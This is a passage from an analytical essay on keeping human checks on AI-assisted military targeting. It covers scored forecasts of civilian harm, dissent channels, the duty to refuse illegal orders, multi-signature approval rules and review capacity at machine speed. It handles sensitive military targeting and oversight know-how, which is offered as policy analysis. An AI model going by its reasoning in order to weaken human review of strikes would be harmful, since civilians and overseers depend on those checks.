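- Probabilities: a 15% chance of harming any civilian and a 2% chance of killing more than ten.
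- Assumptions: the clinic is empty after six, and the software confuses trucks with radars no more often than it did in trials.
- What would prove this wrong: lights or vehicles at the clinic after six, or a report that the radars moved this afternoon.
- How to stop the attack: the duty officer can recall the weapon until it crosses the river, and nobody can after that.

During a mandatory delay, staff can look for the evidence that, according to the statement, would prove the forecast wrong. The official can see from the entry on stopping the attack when approval becomes irreversible.

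US practice already includes some of this. The 2015 instruction requires staff to tell commanders about the assumptions and uncertainties behind the measures they use to reduce harm. The targeting manual also has planners consider how the enemy will react to losing the target, according to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online*. They could do the same for people who live nearby, who may flee or lose their water supply.

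### Scoring the forecasts

A statement of effects that gives probabilities can be checked against what happens. Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist, proposed the standard scoring method in 1950 for weather forecasts. It averages the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, counting an outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is a perfect score, and someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25.

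Suppose 20 orders each carry a forecast of a 10% chance of civilian harm, and harm occurs in 6. The error is 0.9 for each of those 6 and 0.1 for each of the other 14. The Brier score, which is the average squared error, is (6 × 0.81 + 14 × 0.01) ÷ 20 = 0.25, the same as forecasting 50% for every order. Forecasts of 30% would have scored (6 × 0.49 + 14 × 0.09) ÷ 20 = 0.21.

Bad luck is unlikely to explain how often the strikes with 10% forecasts caused harm. If the true risk had been 10% and the strikes were independent, there would have been only about a 1% chance of six or more of the 20 causing harm. But the chance of three or more would have been about a third, so a headquarters shouldn't blame a forecaster for three.

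Forecasting 30% for every order is accurate on average but doesn't help an approver choose between orders. A better forecaster might give 8 orders a 60% risk, with harm in 5 of them, and the other 12 a 10% risk, with harm in 1. The average forecast is still 30%, but the score improves to 0.14 because the forecasts separate most of the dangerous orders from the safe ones. This gives an approver a reason to stop and ask questions about the 8 riskier orders.

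Forecasters also get their best expected score by reporting the risk they believe. If a forecaster believes the risk is p but writes f, their expected score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when f equals p. Understating the risk to get an order approved would therefore damage their record, if someone keeps one.

Keeping an accurate score is difficult because investigators may miss some of the harm. If they discover only 2 of the 6 cases, the 10% forecasts score 0.09 and the 30% forecasts score 0.13, so the worse forecaster looks better. Undercounting is a realistic problem. For airstrikes in Syria, the Pentagon counted 21 civilian deaths, while outside groups estimated between 490 and 1,118, according to RAND figures reported by CBS News. Scoring needs investigators who do not work for the command that ordered the strikes and who use evidence from the ground. It also covers only the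 strikes that went ahead, so it can't test forecasts that led an approver to refuse.

Scoring could also settle some current claims. Shoker and Dorsey report that the Pentagon says an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% in an Army exercise. Nobody has independently verified the claim, and faster checks could make forecasts better or worse, or just produce the same forecasts sooner.

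### Surgical checklists

Surgery provides the best evidence on compulsory forms. A 2009 study by Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues tested a 19-item checklist at eight hospitals around the world. The surgical team paused three times to go through the items aloud. Before the first incision, the surgeon described any critical steps and the expected blood loss, which is a short spoken statement of foreseeable effects.

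In one study, deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and complications from 11% to 7%, after hospitals adopted a surgical checklist. The study had no control group, so other changes may explain part of the improvement, and teams may have taken more care because researchers were watching. But a later Norwegian trial, which randomized the order in which surgical departments adopted the checklist, also found a large fall in complications.

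Ontario then made the checklist effectively compulsory by requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used it. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared more than 100,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before adoption with a similar number in the three months after. The hospitals reported near-perfect compliance, but deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, and neither change was statistically significant. The results don't rule out a worthwhile fall in deaths, and three months may be too short for habits to change.

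Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, suggested in an accompanying editorial that many teams had probably not really used the checklist. In 2012, Shawn Levy and colleagues had watched 142 children's operations at a hospital that reported full compliance and found that no team completed every item. Teams performed about 4 of the 13 items on average. A headquarters that counts completed statements of effects could likewise mistake reported compliance for actual use.

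Training surgical teams to brief one another and speak up seems to reduce deaths. Julia Neily and colleagues reported in 2010 that deaths fell by 18% in US veterans' hospitals that had received this training, compared with 7% in those still waiting for it. The hospitals were not randomly assigned, but the result fits the idea that talking helps more than filling in a form.

### Environmental impact statements

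Since 1970, US federal agencies have had to write a detailed statement before taking any major action that would significantly affect the environment. They may still go ahead once they know the consequences, because the law "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action", as the Supreme Court put it in 1989. A required statement of a strike's effects would work in much the same way, although the law of war would still forbid excessive harm.

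The forecasts have been mediocre. Paul Culhane and colleagues compared 239 predictions from 29 statements with what happened. Only about a third clearly came true, but few were clearly wrong, largely because so many were vague. In Australia, Ralf Buckley's 1991 audit found that testable numerical predictions were on average 44% accurate. They were less accurate where the damage was worse than expected, so approvers would have had the poorest forecasts when they most needed good ones.

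Environmental impact statements grew very long. A 2020 government review found that they averaged more than 600 pages and took about four and a half years to complete. Agencies feared that courts would fault them for omissions, so they included everything they could. This protected the agencies but made it harder for officials to find the important risks. In 2023 Congress limited most statements to 150 pages.

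Even so, Serge Taylor argued in *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984) that the requirement had changed how agencies behaved. They had to hire biologists and other specialists, whose objections carried weight because outsiders could read the statements and sue. Outsiders could not read statements about secret strikes, so a military version would need reviewers with security clearances, outside the chain of command, who could reject a statement.

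### How to prevent boilerplate

Statements become boilerplate when their authors gain nothing by being specific. An author can never be wrong in writing that a strike "may affect civilian infrastructure", but writing that it will probably cut off a clinic's water invites questions and delay. Reviewers with a hundred files to clear tend to check only that each box is filled in. Popular Science reports that the US targeting manual requires target files to have "minimally populated" entries on collateral damage before vetting, which is roughly the same standard.

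A few rules would make empty statements harder to write. The statement should fit on one page and name its author, whose past forecasting scores the approver can see. If events that one office rated 10% likely have happened 30% of the time, the approver can adjust for that when reading its next forecast. Software can flag paragraphs copied from an earlier order, and an outside reviewer can return any statement that makes no testable claim. The author must also have independent access to the evidence, because a statement drafted by the system that proposed the order is not an independent check.

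Requiring a statement of foreseeable effects does not guarantee that the approving official reads it. No public experiment appears to have tested whether approvers who receive such statements understand strikes better than those who do not. A headquarters could run one in an exercise by giving half the approvers a statement and half only the order, then asking each to describe the worst plausible effect without looking at the file. It could also ask real approvers the same question before they sign, and not let them sign if they cannot answer.

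## Can protected dissent stop a bad order in time?

Existing dissent procedures can rarely stop an order that a commander wants to carry out within hours. Most let people record an objection and perhaps receive an answer weeks later. Military lawyers can object in time, but commanders may overrule them, and in 2025 the Pentagon began replacing its most senior ones. A rule that lets any one key-holder pause an order would catch many more mistakes but would also delay many sound orders.

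### Four powers a dissenter can have

Suppose an analyst knows about a clinic in the target area and objects to the strike. A dissent procedure could give her one or more of four powers:

- **To record the objection.** Her memo goes into a file, where investigators may find it after the strike.
- **To have it answered.** A superior must reply with reasons, though the reply may come too late.
- **To pause the action.** The strike waits while somebody telephones the clinic.
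- **To refuse to take part.** She stops working on the strike, which goes ahead if someone else can do her job.

Real systems combine these powers with very different speeds.

| System | Strongest power | Speed | Protection | Record of changed decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Department Dissent Channel | An answer | 30–60 working days | Rules against reprisal | Few public examples |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission's differing professional opinions | An answer after a panel review, with an appeal | About four months, sometimes years | Rules against reprisal | Some technical changes |
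| NASA's dissenting opinions | An answer before launch | Hours to weeks | A separate chain of engineers and safety officials | Mixed |
| Military legal advisers | Advice before a strike | Minutes to hours | A law against interfering with their advice | Some strikes reportedly called off |
| Duty to refuse unlawful orders | Refusal | Immediate | None unless a court agrees the order was unlawful | Very few known cases |

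### The Dissent Channel

The State Department's Dissent Channel, through which American diplomats can object to policy, grew out of the Vietnam War. When diplomats signed a protest against the 1970 invasion of Cambodia, President Nixon called a senior official to demand that the department fire them. The department did not fire them, and in February 1971 it gave officers the right to submit a dissenting statement "without fear of pressure or penalty", according to The Foreign Service Journal (2023).

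State Department staff could record an objection before they had a right to an answer. *The State Department Dissent Channel*, a history from the diplomats' union AFSA, recounts that the first detailed instructions on dissent appeared in November 1971. The chairperson of the Open Forum, a staff group that debated policy, objected that the instructions did not oblige the department to act on a dissent. In April 1972 the department formally created the channel and made its Policy Planning Staff responsible for handling the messages.

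That staff has two working days to acknowledge a message and 30 to 60 working days to reply in substance, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). The channel gives nobody the power to pause a policy in the meantime. The department receives few messages a year and doesn't publish them. Judging by the few that have become public, dissent messages seem to rarely affect foreign policy.

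The most famous dissent came in April 1971, when Archer Blood, the US consul general in Dacca, and 20 of his staff protested against Washington's silence while the Pakistani army killed civilians in what is now Bangladesh. They were reporting what they had seen and believed what they wrote. Nixon continued to support Pakistan, and Blood lost his post.

The Foreign Service Journal says more recent dissents have led to new policies, but outsiders can't check because the messages are still classified. The successes it can describe are more modest. The union's 2023 dissent awards, which don't require use of the channel, went to employees who had won benefits for the same-sex partners of local staff, better emergency procedures at an embassy and more support for dependents with disabilities.

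Adding signatures has not obviously helped. A former deputy secretary said in the Centre for Public Impact's *The state of the State Department* that a 2016 cable on Syria had 51 signatures, and that a 2017 cable against President Trump's order restricting travel from seven mainly Muslim countries had more than a thousand. The White House press secretary responded that the signers of the second cable should "get with the program or they can go". Courts blocked the travel order within days.

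One diplomat then argued that only "the most proximate implementer" of a policy should be entitled to a timely reply from the secretary of state. A letter in The Foreign Service Journal (2017) disputed this. Such a limit has some merit for military orders, since one analyst who knows about the clinic is more useful than a thousand officials who dislike the war. But it would shut out an engineer in another building who knows how often the software mistakes buses for armoured carriers.

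The channel still existed, at least on paper, in May 2026, when the State Department's manual referred to it and exempted its messages from the review required for employees' public statements. But conditions for using it had become less favorable. In February 2025 Trump signed an executive order on foreign relations that makes failure to implement his policy faithfully grounds for discipline, including dismissal. The order's reasoning is that the Constitution gives the president control of foreign policy and that diplomats work for him. It applies to people who don't carry out policy, and someone can object privately while still carrying it out. But an employee deciding whether to sign a cable may not want to rely on that distinction.

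Reuters reported in March 2025 that more than 700 officials had signed a dissent against the dismantling of USAID, the US foreign aid agency. The dismantling went ahead, and the State Department took over the remaining programmes in July. Jeremy Lewin, who had played a major part in dismantling USAID, was head of policy planning until late October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Six Senior State Department Officials Leave*. An employee who objected to that decision during his tenure would have been writing to the office of someone who had helped to make it.

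### Regulators and rocket engineers

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, has a more demanding procedure. An employee who disagrees with a safety decision can file a differing professional opinion. A panel of usually three people, including one from a list the employee proposes, studies the dispute. A senior manager then decides, and the employee can appeal. The agency aims to finish in about four months.

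The reactor normally keeps running during the review. In 2013 Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued that its two reactors should shut down until the owner showed that they could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The agency rejected his opinion and then his appeal in 2014. Joram Hopenfeld, an agency engineer, raised concerns about cracked steam-generator tubes in the early 1990s. An advisory panel did not find merit in any of his concerns until 2001, when it supported some of them, which led to further research.

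The agency's non-concurrence process is a better model for military orders because it works before anyone signs. An employee can decline to endorse a draft and explain why. The explanation and a written response then go with the draft to the official who signs it. That official can still approve the draft but can't plausibly claim to have been unaware of the objection.

NASA changed its rules after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had worried that a piece of foam had damaged the wing at launch and had asked for images, but managers did not obtain them. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote a blunt warning that he never sent. Under the current rules, an engineer can file a formal dissenting opinion, which goes up through both project managers and a separate chain of engineering, safety or medical officials. If the managers and officials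 can't agree, the dispute can reach the head of NASA.

Dissenters with rank and formal standing did not always succeed. Before a July 2006 launch, NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer recommended against flying because foam might break off again. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight was safe. In February 2009, managers postponed a launch after engineers, in a review lasting more than 12 hours, could not yet explain the risk from a valve that had broken on an earlier flight. The shuttle flew three weeks later.

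NASA's engineers could affect the decision because the agency had scheduled a review before launch and would not fly without one. NASA could also delay a launch by three weeks, whereas commanders can't wait that long to strike most targets.

### Lawyers in the operations room

Military lawyers come closest to combining speed with access. Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders, and American lawyers often sit in the room where officers direct strikes. The lawyers advise the commander, who makes the decision. US law forbids Pentagon officials to interfere with the independence of that advice.

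A lawyer's objection can stop a strike within minutes if the commander listens. Seymour Hersh reported in The New Yorker that in October 2001 a drone followed a convoy Americans believed was carrying the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and that General Tommy Franks held fire because his lawyer objected. If Omar was there, the United States lost a chance to kill him.

In November 2025 NBC News reported a less successful objection. Since September, US forces had been attacking boats they accused of carrying drugs in the Caribbean and the Pacific. According to NBC, the senior lawyer at the responsible command had warned in August that such strikes could amount to unlawful killings, and more senior officials, including lawyers at the Justice Department, overruled him. The Pentagon denied that any of its lawyers who knew about the operations had raised such concerns. The administration argues that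 the United States is in an armed conflict with the cartels, so their boats are military targets. If NBC is right, this lawyer, unlike most dissenters, objected before the first strike and received an answer.

In February 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force and sought a new one for the Navy. He said he did not want them to be "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief". A secretary is entitled to advisers he trusts, and the replacements would also be military lawyers. Critics fear the effect on the hundreds of junior lawyers who advise on strikes. The law still protects their independence, but they have seen senior lawyers dismissed without any finding of misconduct.

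A month earlier, Trump had removed about 17 inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, including those at the Pentagon and the State Department. Their offices investigate claims that superiors have punished people for reporting wrongdoing. The dismissal emails cited "changing priorities", and Trump said such removals were common. Ronald Reagan did replace inspectors general when he took office, but the law now requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found the removals unlawful but did not reinstate the eight who had sued, because the president could give notice and remove them again.

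Hegseth also announced changes to how military inspectors general handle complaints. In September 2025 he told senior officers that people had turned the system into a weapon, that commanders were "walking on eggshells", and that there would be no more frivolous or anonymous complaints. Some commanders probably do face malicious complaints, but an analyst who fears her commander has the most reason to complain anonymously. The Pentagon's inspector general was still publishing criticism of the department in May 2026, when it released the evaluation that faulted the department's handling of its civilian-harm plan.

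### The duty to refuse

American service members must obey lawful orders, and military law presumes that an order is lawful. The presumption doesn't cover "a patently illegal order, such as one that directs the commission of a crime". Someone who refuses any other order risks punishment, because a military judge decides afterwards whether it was lawful. In 1995 Michael New, an Army medic, refused to wear United Nations insignia for a peacekeeping mission because he believed the order was illegal. The judge ruled that it was lawful, and New received a bad-conduct discharge.

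Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, is the best-known American example of a soldier stopping a crime. During the My Lai massacre of March 1968, he landed between American troops and Vietnamese civilians, told his crew to shoot the troops if they attacked the civilians, and had the civilians flown out. His radio report helped end the killing. Fellow soldiers shunned him for years, and the Army did not properly recognize his heroism with a medal until 1998.

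Thompson could see the bodies, but an official who approves an attack on "class 7" targets sees an order number and a box on a map. The duty to refuse applies when an order is obviously criminal, so it does little to help an approver to whom nothing about the order is obvious.

But an approver has more freedom than a soldier under orders. If a rule requires an official's consent before an order is valid, withholding consent is not disobedience, and the official need not show that the strike would be a crime. Not knowing what "class 7" means is a good enough reason to refuse. A force should put this in writing, because officers who have spent decades obeying orders may treat a request for a signature as another order.

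### The video on illegal orders

On 18 November 2025 Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, and five other Democratic members of Congress released a video addressed to the military and the intelligence services. "Our laws are clear," Kelly said. "You can refuse illegal orders." The speakers did not identify any illegal order. According to Fox News' *Federal judge blocks Pentagon from demoting Mark Kelly over controversial military video*, Trump accused them of sedition, and Hegseth opened a review of Kelly, the only one of the six over whom he claimed authority, because Kelly had formally retired from the military and so remained under the Pentagon's jurisdiction.

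Hegseth censured Kelly on 5 January 2026 and began a process that could lower Kelly's retired rank and pay. Hegseth's letter accused him of describing lawful operations as illegal over several months and of advising troops to refuse related orders. According to ABC News (2026), the White House also complained that the lawmakers had encouraged troops to defy lawful orders.

At the appeal hearing in May, the Justice Department's lawyer, John Bailey, said the case rested on a pattern of statements by Kelly, including interviews about the boat strikes and the use of the National Guard in American cities. He accepted that an instructor at a military academy could teach the duty to refuse illegal orders. According to Mountain Media News' *Whether Sen. Mark Kelly advised ‘disobedience’ to service members*, Bailey said that retired officers who wanted to speak as Kelly had were free to resign their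 commissions, and that the government did not claim the same power over the 17 million veterans with no remaining tie to the military. His main precedent was Parker v. Levy (1974), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of an Army doctor who had urged soldiers to refuse to go to Vietnam.

The administration has some reason to worry. An army can't function if each soldier decides which wars are legal, and troops who hear that unspecified orders are illegal may hesitate over lawful ones. Haley Fuller, writing for Military.com, called the video misguided because it gave no examples and ignored the risk to anyone who acted on it. But the speakers were repeating a rule that the academies teach, and Hegseth himself had said in 2016 that the military would not follow unlawful orders.

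The boat strikes show how hard the rule can be to apply. During the first one, on 2 September 2025, a second attack reportedly killed survivors clinging to the wreckage. Kelly said on CNN that this seemed to be a war crime and that he would have refused to carry it out. The Pentagon's law-of-war manual gives firing on shipwrecked people as its example of a clearly illegal order. The White House answered that the admiral in charge had acted lawfully to make sure the boat was destroyed. The person who carried out the attack could have understood the order either as an illegal one to kill survivors or as a lawful one to destroy the boat.

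In February 2026 a grand jury refused to indict the six lawmakers. Two days later Judge Richard Leon, a George W. Bush appointee, barred Hegseth from punishing Kelly while the senator's lawsuit continued. Leon held in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) that Kelly would probably win on free-speech grounds, because no court had ever applied the limits on serving members' speech to retired ones. He also excused Kelly from going through the military's own appeals first. Hegseth had written the censure, which was the only factual basis for the demotion, and the government said he would also make the final decision, so Leon thought the outcome was almost certain. Many officers who suffer reprisals must first appeal within Hegseth's department.

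The government appealed on 24 February. In May, two of the three appeal judges were openly sceptical. *Appeals court appears poised to reject Hegseth's bid to punish Mark Kelly* (Cole, 2026) reports that one of them, Florence Pan, objected to making veterans give up their retired status to repeat what she called "a textbook example" from the academies. The third judge, Karen Henderson, seemed somewhat sympathetic to the government. The Arizona Daily Star's *Hegseth ouster stalls, but Kelly feud goes on* reported that the appeal was still open in November, after the House had voted narrowly to shelve impeachment articles that included the treatment of Kelly.

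If Kelly wins, retired officers will be able to speak more freely about illegal orders, but analysts, lawyers and key-holders still in uniform will gain almost nothing, because Leon's reasoning leaves the limits on their speech in place. They also have less access to the press than a senator, and few of them could afford a similar lawsuit.

### One objection or three refusals

An approval rule can let dissenters pause an order without requiring anyone to show courage in public. Under the three-of-five rule, blocking an order takes three refusals. If each official independently spots a serious flaw only 30% of the time, the group stops about 16% of flawed orders.

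Now suppose a single objection pauses the order. The flaw gets through only if all five officials miss it, which has a probability of (0.7)⁵, or 17%. So the rule catches 83% of flawed orders.

Officials also object by mistake. If each objects to a sound order 5% of the time, the three-refusal rule stops about 0.1% of sound orders, while the single-objection rule pauses 23%. If 5 of every 100 orders are flawed, the single-objection rule would produce about 26 pauses per 100 orders, 4 of them justified. A force that treated each pause as a veto would block more than a fifth of its sound orders.

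A better rule would use the pause to tell the other officials about the objection and then let them vote again. Assume that each of them recognizes a real flaw 80% of the time once someone has pointed it out, and accepts a mistaken objection 10% of the time. The original objectors don't change their minds, and blocking the order still takes three refusals.

| Rule | Flawed orders blocked | Sound orders blocked |
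|---|---|---|
| Three refusals, no discussion | 16% | 0.1% |
| One objection is a veto | 83% | 23% |
| One objection pauses the order, then a second vote | 82% | 1.8% |

The second vote keeps nearly all the benefit of the veto and removes most of its harm, although it still delays 23% of sound orders. The 80% and 10% figures are guesses, and nobody has measured them for military officials. The 80% figure may be reasonable when the objector is sincere, because in experiments authentic dissent changed people's thinking more than role-played criticism did. It would be much too high for a group that wants the strike and resents the interruption.

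The US Navy already gives this kind of power to very junior people. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck may suspend landings at once if something looks unsafe, as Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts described in 1987. The Navy doesn't punish sailors who turn out to be wrong. A mistaken objection usually means only that an aircraft flies one more circuit and burns some fuel, so the Navy can tolerate many of them. Pausing a strike on a building is more serious, but often much less serious than bombing the wrong one.

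### Why shared briefings matter

All these figures assume that the officials notice flaws independently. Suppose instead that they all read the same summary, which omits the clinic 60% of the time. When the summary mentions the clinic, each official has a 75% chance of seeing the problem, so each still spots the flaw 30% of the time overall. But the chance that at least one of the five objects falls from 83% to 40%, because none of them can see the problem when the summary omits the clinic. Adding ten more officials who read the same summary would not help.

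Giving the officials different evidence requires a rule that lets any one of them pause the order and show the others what they missed. One official could examine the raw images, another the records of who lives inside the box, and a third the software's test results. Dividing the evidence this way makes the three-refusal rule less effective, because if only one official has seen the clinic, only that official will refuse, and the other four can approve the strike.

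### Retaliation, removal and bad faith

Retaliation against a dissenter rarely looks like punishment. It may be a transfer, a lukewarm evaluation or a missed promotion, and the commander can usually give another reason for it. Gene Tate, who worked in the Pentagon inspector general's office on the case of a 2019 strike that killed about 80 people in Baghuz, Syria, told The New York Times that his superiors forced him out after he complained about inaction. A later Army review found no violation of the law of war. Rules against reprisal do little if the dissenter has to prove the commander's motive. Key-holders would be safer if they served fixed terms and someone outside the command wrote their evaluations.

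Anonymity protects dissenters more directly but weakens their objections, because colleagues can't judge what an unnamed person knows or ask follow-up questions. Cryptography offers a partial compromise for signatures. In ordinary multi-signature systems, anybody can see which officials signed, and therefore who refused. Some threshold schemes produce a single signature that doesn't show which three of the five took part. In 2022 Dan Boneh and Chelsea Komlo described a version in which only a designated tracer can identify the signers. An inspector acting as the tracer could hold officials to account, while their commander would see only whether the order had passed. The secrecy would not last long if the commander could ask all five officials whether they had signed.

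A commander can also get around dissent by replacing the signers. In October 1973 Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to fire Archibald Cox, the Watergate special prosecutor. Richardson resigned instead. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused, and Robert Bork, next in line, dismissed Cox the same evening. The two refusals delayed the order by only a few hours, but the public reaction soon forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor.

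Under a three-of-five rule, dismissing two dissenters without replacing them would backfire, because any one of the remaining three could then block the order. So a commander would want to replace them or lower the number of signatures required. Either change should require three signatures and a delay of several days, and a new key-holder should not be able to sign orders already in the queue. Otherwise the commander could get a blocked order approved by choosing new signers or requiring fewer signatures.

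A signer acting in bad faith can abuse the single-objection rule, as with an instant stop. A force can limit the harm by allowing each official one pause per order, for perhaps two hours, and requiring a specific reason. All pauses on an order should run at the same time, so that five officials can't extend the delay by taking turns. The power to pause is weaker than the power to cancel an order in a timelock, because the order stands unless the objection persuades enough of the other officials.

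Deciding who is acting in bad faith is harder, because a commander may see every objection that way. Test orders would help here too. Suppose each official reviews 40 sound test orders, and honest officials wrongly object to 5% of them, or two on average. An official who objects to 15 is either careless or obstructive. One who objects to three is well within the normal range, even if the objections annoy the commander.

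## Which of these procedures can survive machine speed?

When a headquarters makes a thousand decisions an hour, none of the four remedies can apply to every order. Officials can still apply them to the rules under which machines act, if they approve those rules in advance and reopen them when conditions change. A modest staff could, however, review each planned strike on a building, even at the reported pace of the 2026 air campaign against Iran.

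### How many orders a staff can review

The figures below are an illustration, not a measurement of any real headquarters. They start from the 18th Airborne Corps's goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour and its staff of 20. If one person makes each decision, that person has 72 seconds. If three people must sign, each has 24 seconds. The general formula is:

orders per hour = reviewers × reviews per reviewer per hour ÷ signatures needed

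If a review takes ten minutes, each reviewer completes six an hour, so 20 reviewers can approve at most 20 × 6 ÷ 3 = 40 orders an hour when each order needs three signatures.

| Time per review | Orders per hour, one signature | Orders per hour, three signatures |
|---|---|---|
| 24 seconds | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 minutes | 600 | 200 |
| 10 minutes | 120 | 40 |
| 1 hour | 20 | about 7 |

To approve 1,000 orders an hour, with three signers each reviewing every order for ten minutes, the headquarters would need 500 reviewers on duty. Staffing that around the clock would take more than 2,000 people, roughly as many as worked in the 2003 targeting cell whose output 20 people matched with the software.

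Air campaigns run much more slowly than that. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* (2026), a commentary from a British defence institute, cites claims that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. That is about 42 an hour, so 20 reviewers on duty all day could have given nearly every target three ten-minute reviews. Review would be harder than this average suggests, because strikes come in waves and ten minutes is enough to read a file but not to order a drone pass. But a force that can fly a thousand strikes in a day can probably find the 80 or 90 people needed to staff those 20 posts around the clock.

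Software can hold any number of orders for two hours without any labour. At 1,000 orders an hour, 2,000 would be waiting at any moment, and the staff of 20 could review only 80 of them before the two hours ran out. The other 96% would be delayed but not reviewed.

A headquarters can raise its capacity by adding reviewers, and it could draw them from the people the software has freed. If it kept a tenth of the 2003 cell as reviewers, 200 people on duty could approve 400 orders an hour. It could also require one signature instead of three, which would triple capacity and lose little protection if the three signers would have read the same summary. Or the three signers could divide the ten minutes of work, as long as any one of them could pause the order. That would also triple capacity, from 40 to 120 orders an hour.

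### The case for speed

Some targets can be attacked only within minutes. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews could launch a Scud missile at Israel or Saudi Arabia and drive the launcher away within that time. Coalition aircraft flew more than a thousand sorties against the launchers, but the US Air Force's postwar survey could not confirm that they had destroyed any. A mandatory two-hour check would in effect rule out attacking such a target.

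Incoming fire leaves even less time. In *Beyond Targeting*, a paper for Georgetown University, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) note that the Aegis and Patriot air defences, which date from the 1980s, can engage missiles and aircraft automatically once operators activate that mode. A ship's crew that had to review and approve each shot could lose the ship before approving the second one.

An opponent may also impose no delay on its own forces. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group behind the five-second proposal, accepts that the side that observes, decides and acts faster has a structural advantage. The idea comes from John Boyd, an Air Force colonel who described combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. If one side takes ten minutes per cycle and the other takes two, the slower side is always responding to a situation that the faster side has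 already changed. Opponents will also jam radio links, and a drone that needs permission for every attack then cannot attack.

Speed can protect civilians too. Khan found in Pentagon records that people often died because they entered the target area after the last look. A shorter interval between that look and the explosion would give people less time to enter.

The Pentagon has adopted speed as policy. In the 9 January 2026 AI strategy of the Department of War, the administration's new name for the Defense Department, Pete Hegseth told commanders that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning that a system does not do quite what its users intend. The strategy is mainly about adopting AI quickly. It calls for the latest commercial models to be in use within 30 days of public release, and it creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that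 can waive requirements not set by statute. But one of its seven leading projects concerns combat decisions, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

Each leading project in the strategy must report every month on how fast it deploys and on its "operational cycle-time", which gives its managers a reason to treat a review as lost time, even though the strategy doesn't tell officers to spend less time on a strike. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes the Pentagon for measuring success by the rate of adoption and not by reliability. That is slightly unfair, since Hegseth also ordered measures of "mission impact". But he did not order a count of mistaken strikes, and a project could score well on every measure he listed while its errors rose.

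The waiver board also affects whether a safeguard should be written into policy or law. The board exists mainly to clear obstacles to fielding software, and it may never touch a rule about approving strikes. But officials can waive a minimum delay much more easily if it exists only in Pentagon policy than if Congress has put it into law.

### Do faster decisions win wars?

Faster decisions help only if they are right. In a US Air Force experiment near Las Vegas in the summer of 2025, teams matched aircraft and weapons to targets with and without AI. According to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the human team produced three in about 16 minutes. But Major General Robert Claude, who described the results, said not all the software's options were workable. For example, it could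 pair a target with an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud.

He didn't say how many options failed. If an officer needs 90 seconds to check each of the ten, the checking takes 15 minutes, and the whole process is about as slow as before, though it produces more options. Claude blamed the developers' two-week preparation time and expected later versions to account for such details, so this fault may not last. But as software improves at generating options, checking them will take up a growing share of the time, and an officer in a hurry will be tempted to skip it.

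Speed can't correct bad information either. RUSI's commentary says the strike on the school in Minab, which it reports killed nearly 200 civilians, appears to have resulted from faulty historical data. If so, a faster process would have delivered the same faulty data sooner.

There is some historical evidence that tempo wins battles. Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940, partly because its commanders reacted faster than the French. In 1967 Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground in a few hours. But the effect of tempo is hard to separate from the effects of surprise, training and the enemy's mistakes, and a quick victory often does not settle a war. Germany still lost the Second World War. American forces reached Baghdad within three weeks in 2003 and then spent more than eight years in Iraq. In *The Allure of Battle* (2017), the historian Cathal Nolan argues that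 attrition, not brilliant quick victories, decided most wars between great powers.

The argument for speed is therefore much stronger when two ships are firing at each other than when an air force is choosing buildings to bomb. A two-hour delay could mean losing a ship, but it is hard to think of a war lost because approving strikes on houses took two extra hours.

### Nuclear launch, where the opponent sets the clock

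A nuclear attack is the hardest case for any delay. A missile from the other side of the world can reach the United States in 30 minutes, and one from a nearby submarine in 15 (Blair, 2018, *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*). If the president wants to fire the land-based missiles before the incoming warheads destroy them, the launch sequence takes up about five minutes of that time, and detecting and assessing the attack takes up more of it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) reports analysts' estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide.

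In Blair's bleaker account, the briefing may last only 30 seconds in some situations, and the president may have six minutes or less to decide. He adds that in exercises and real alerts, the notification often failed to reach key advisers in time. According to Reader Supported News' *The President's Weapon*, a missile from a Russian submarine in the Atlantic could hit the White House seven or eight minutes after detection, and confirming the launch could take five to seven minutes. That leaves zero to three minutes for the decision.

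The warning may also be false. One night in June 1980, an aide told Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, that thousands of Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski was preparing to wake the president when the aide called back to say it was a false alarm.

Most proposals for a second approver deal with a different danger, a president who starts a nuclear war without good reason. Today the president needs nobody's consent to use nuclear weapons first. In *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, Betts and Waxman (2017) would require two certificates. The defense secretary would certify that the order really came from the president, and the attorney general that it was legal. Betts and Waxman argue that the certificates would also protect a president's authority, because officers would not have to guess whether a strange order was genuine or lawful.

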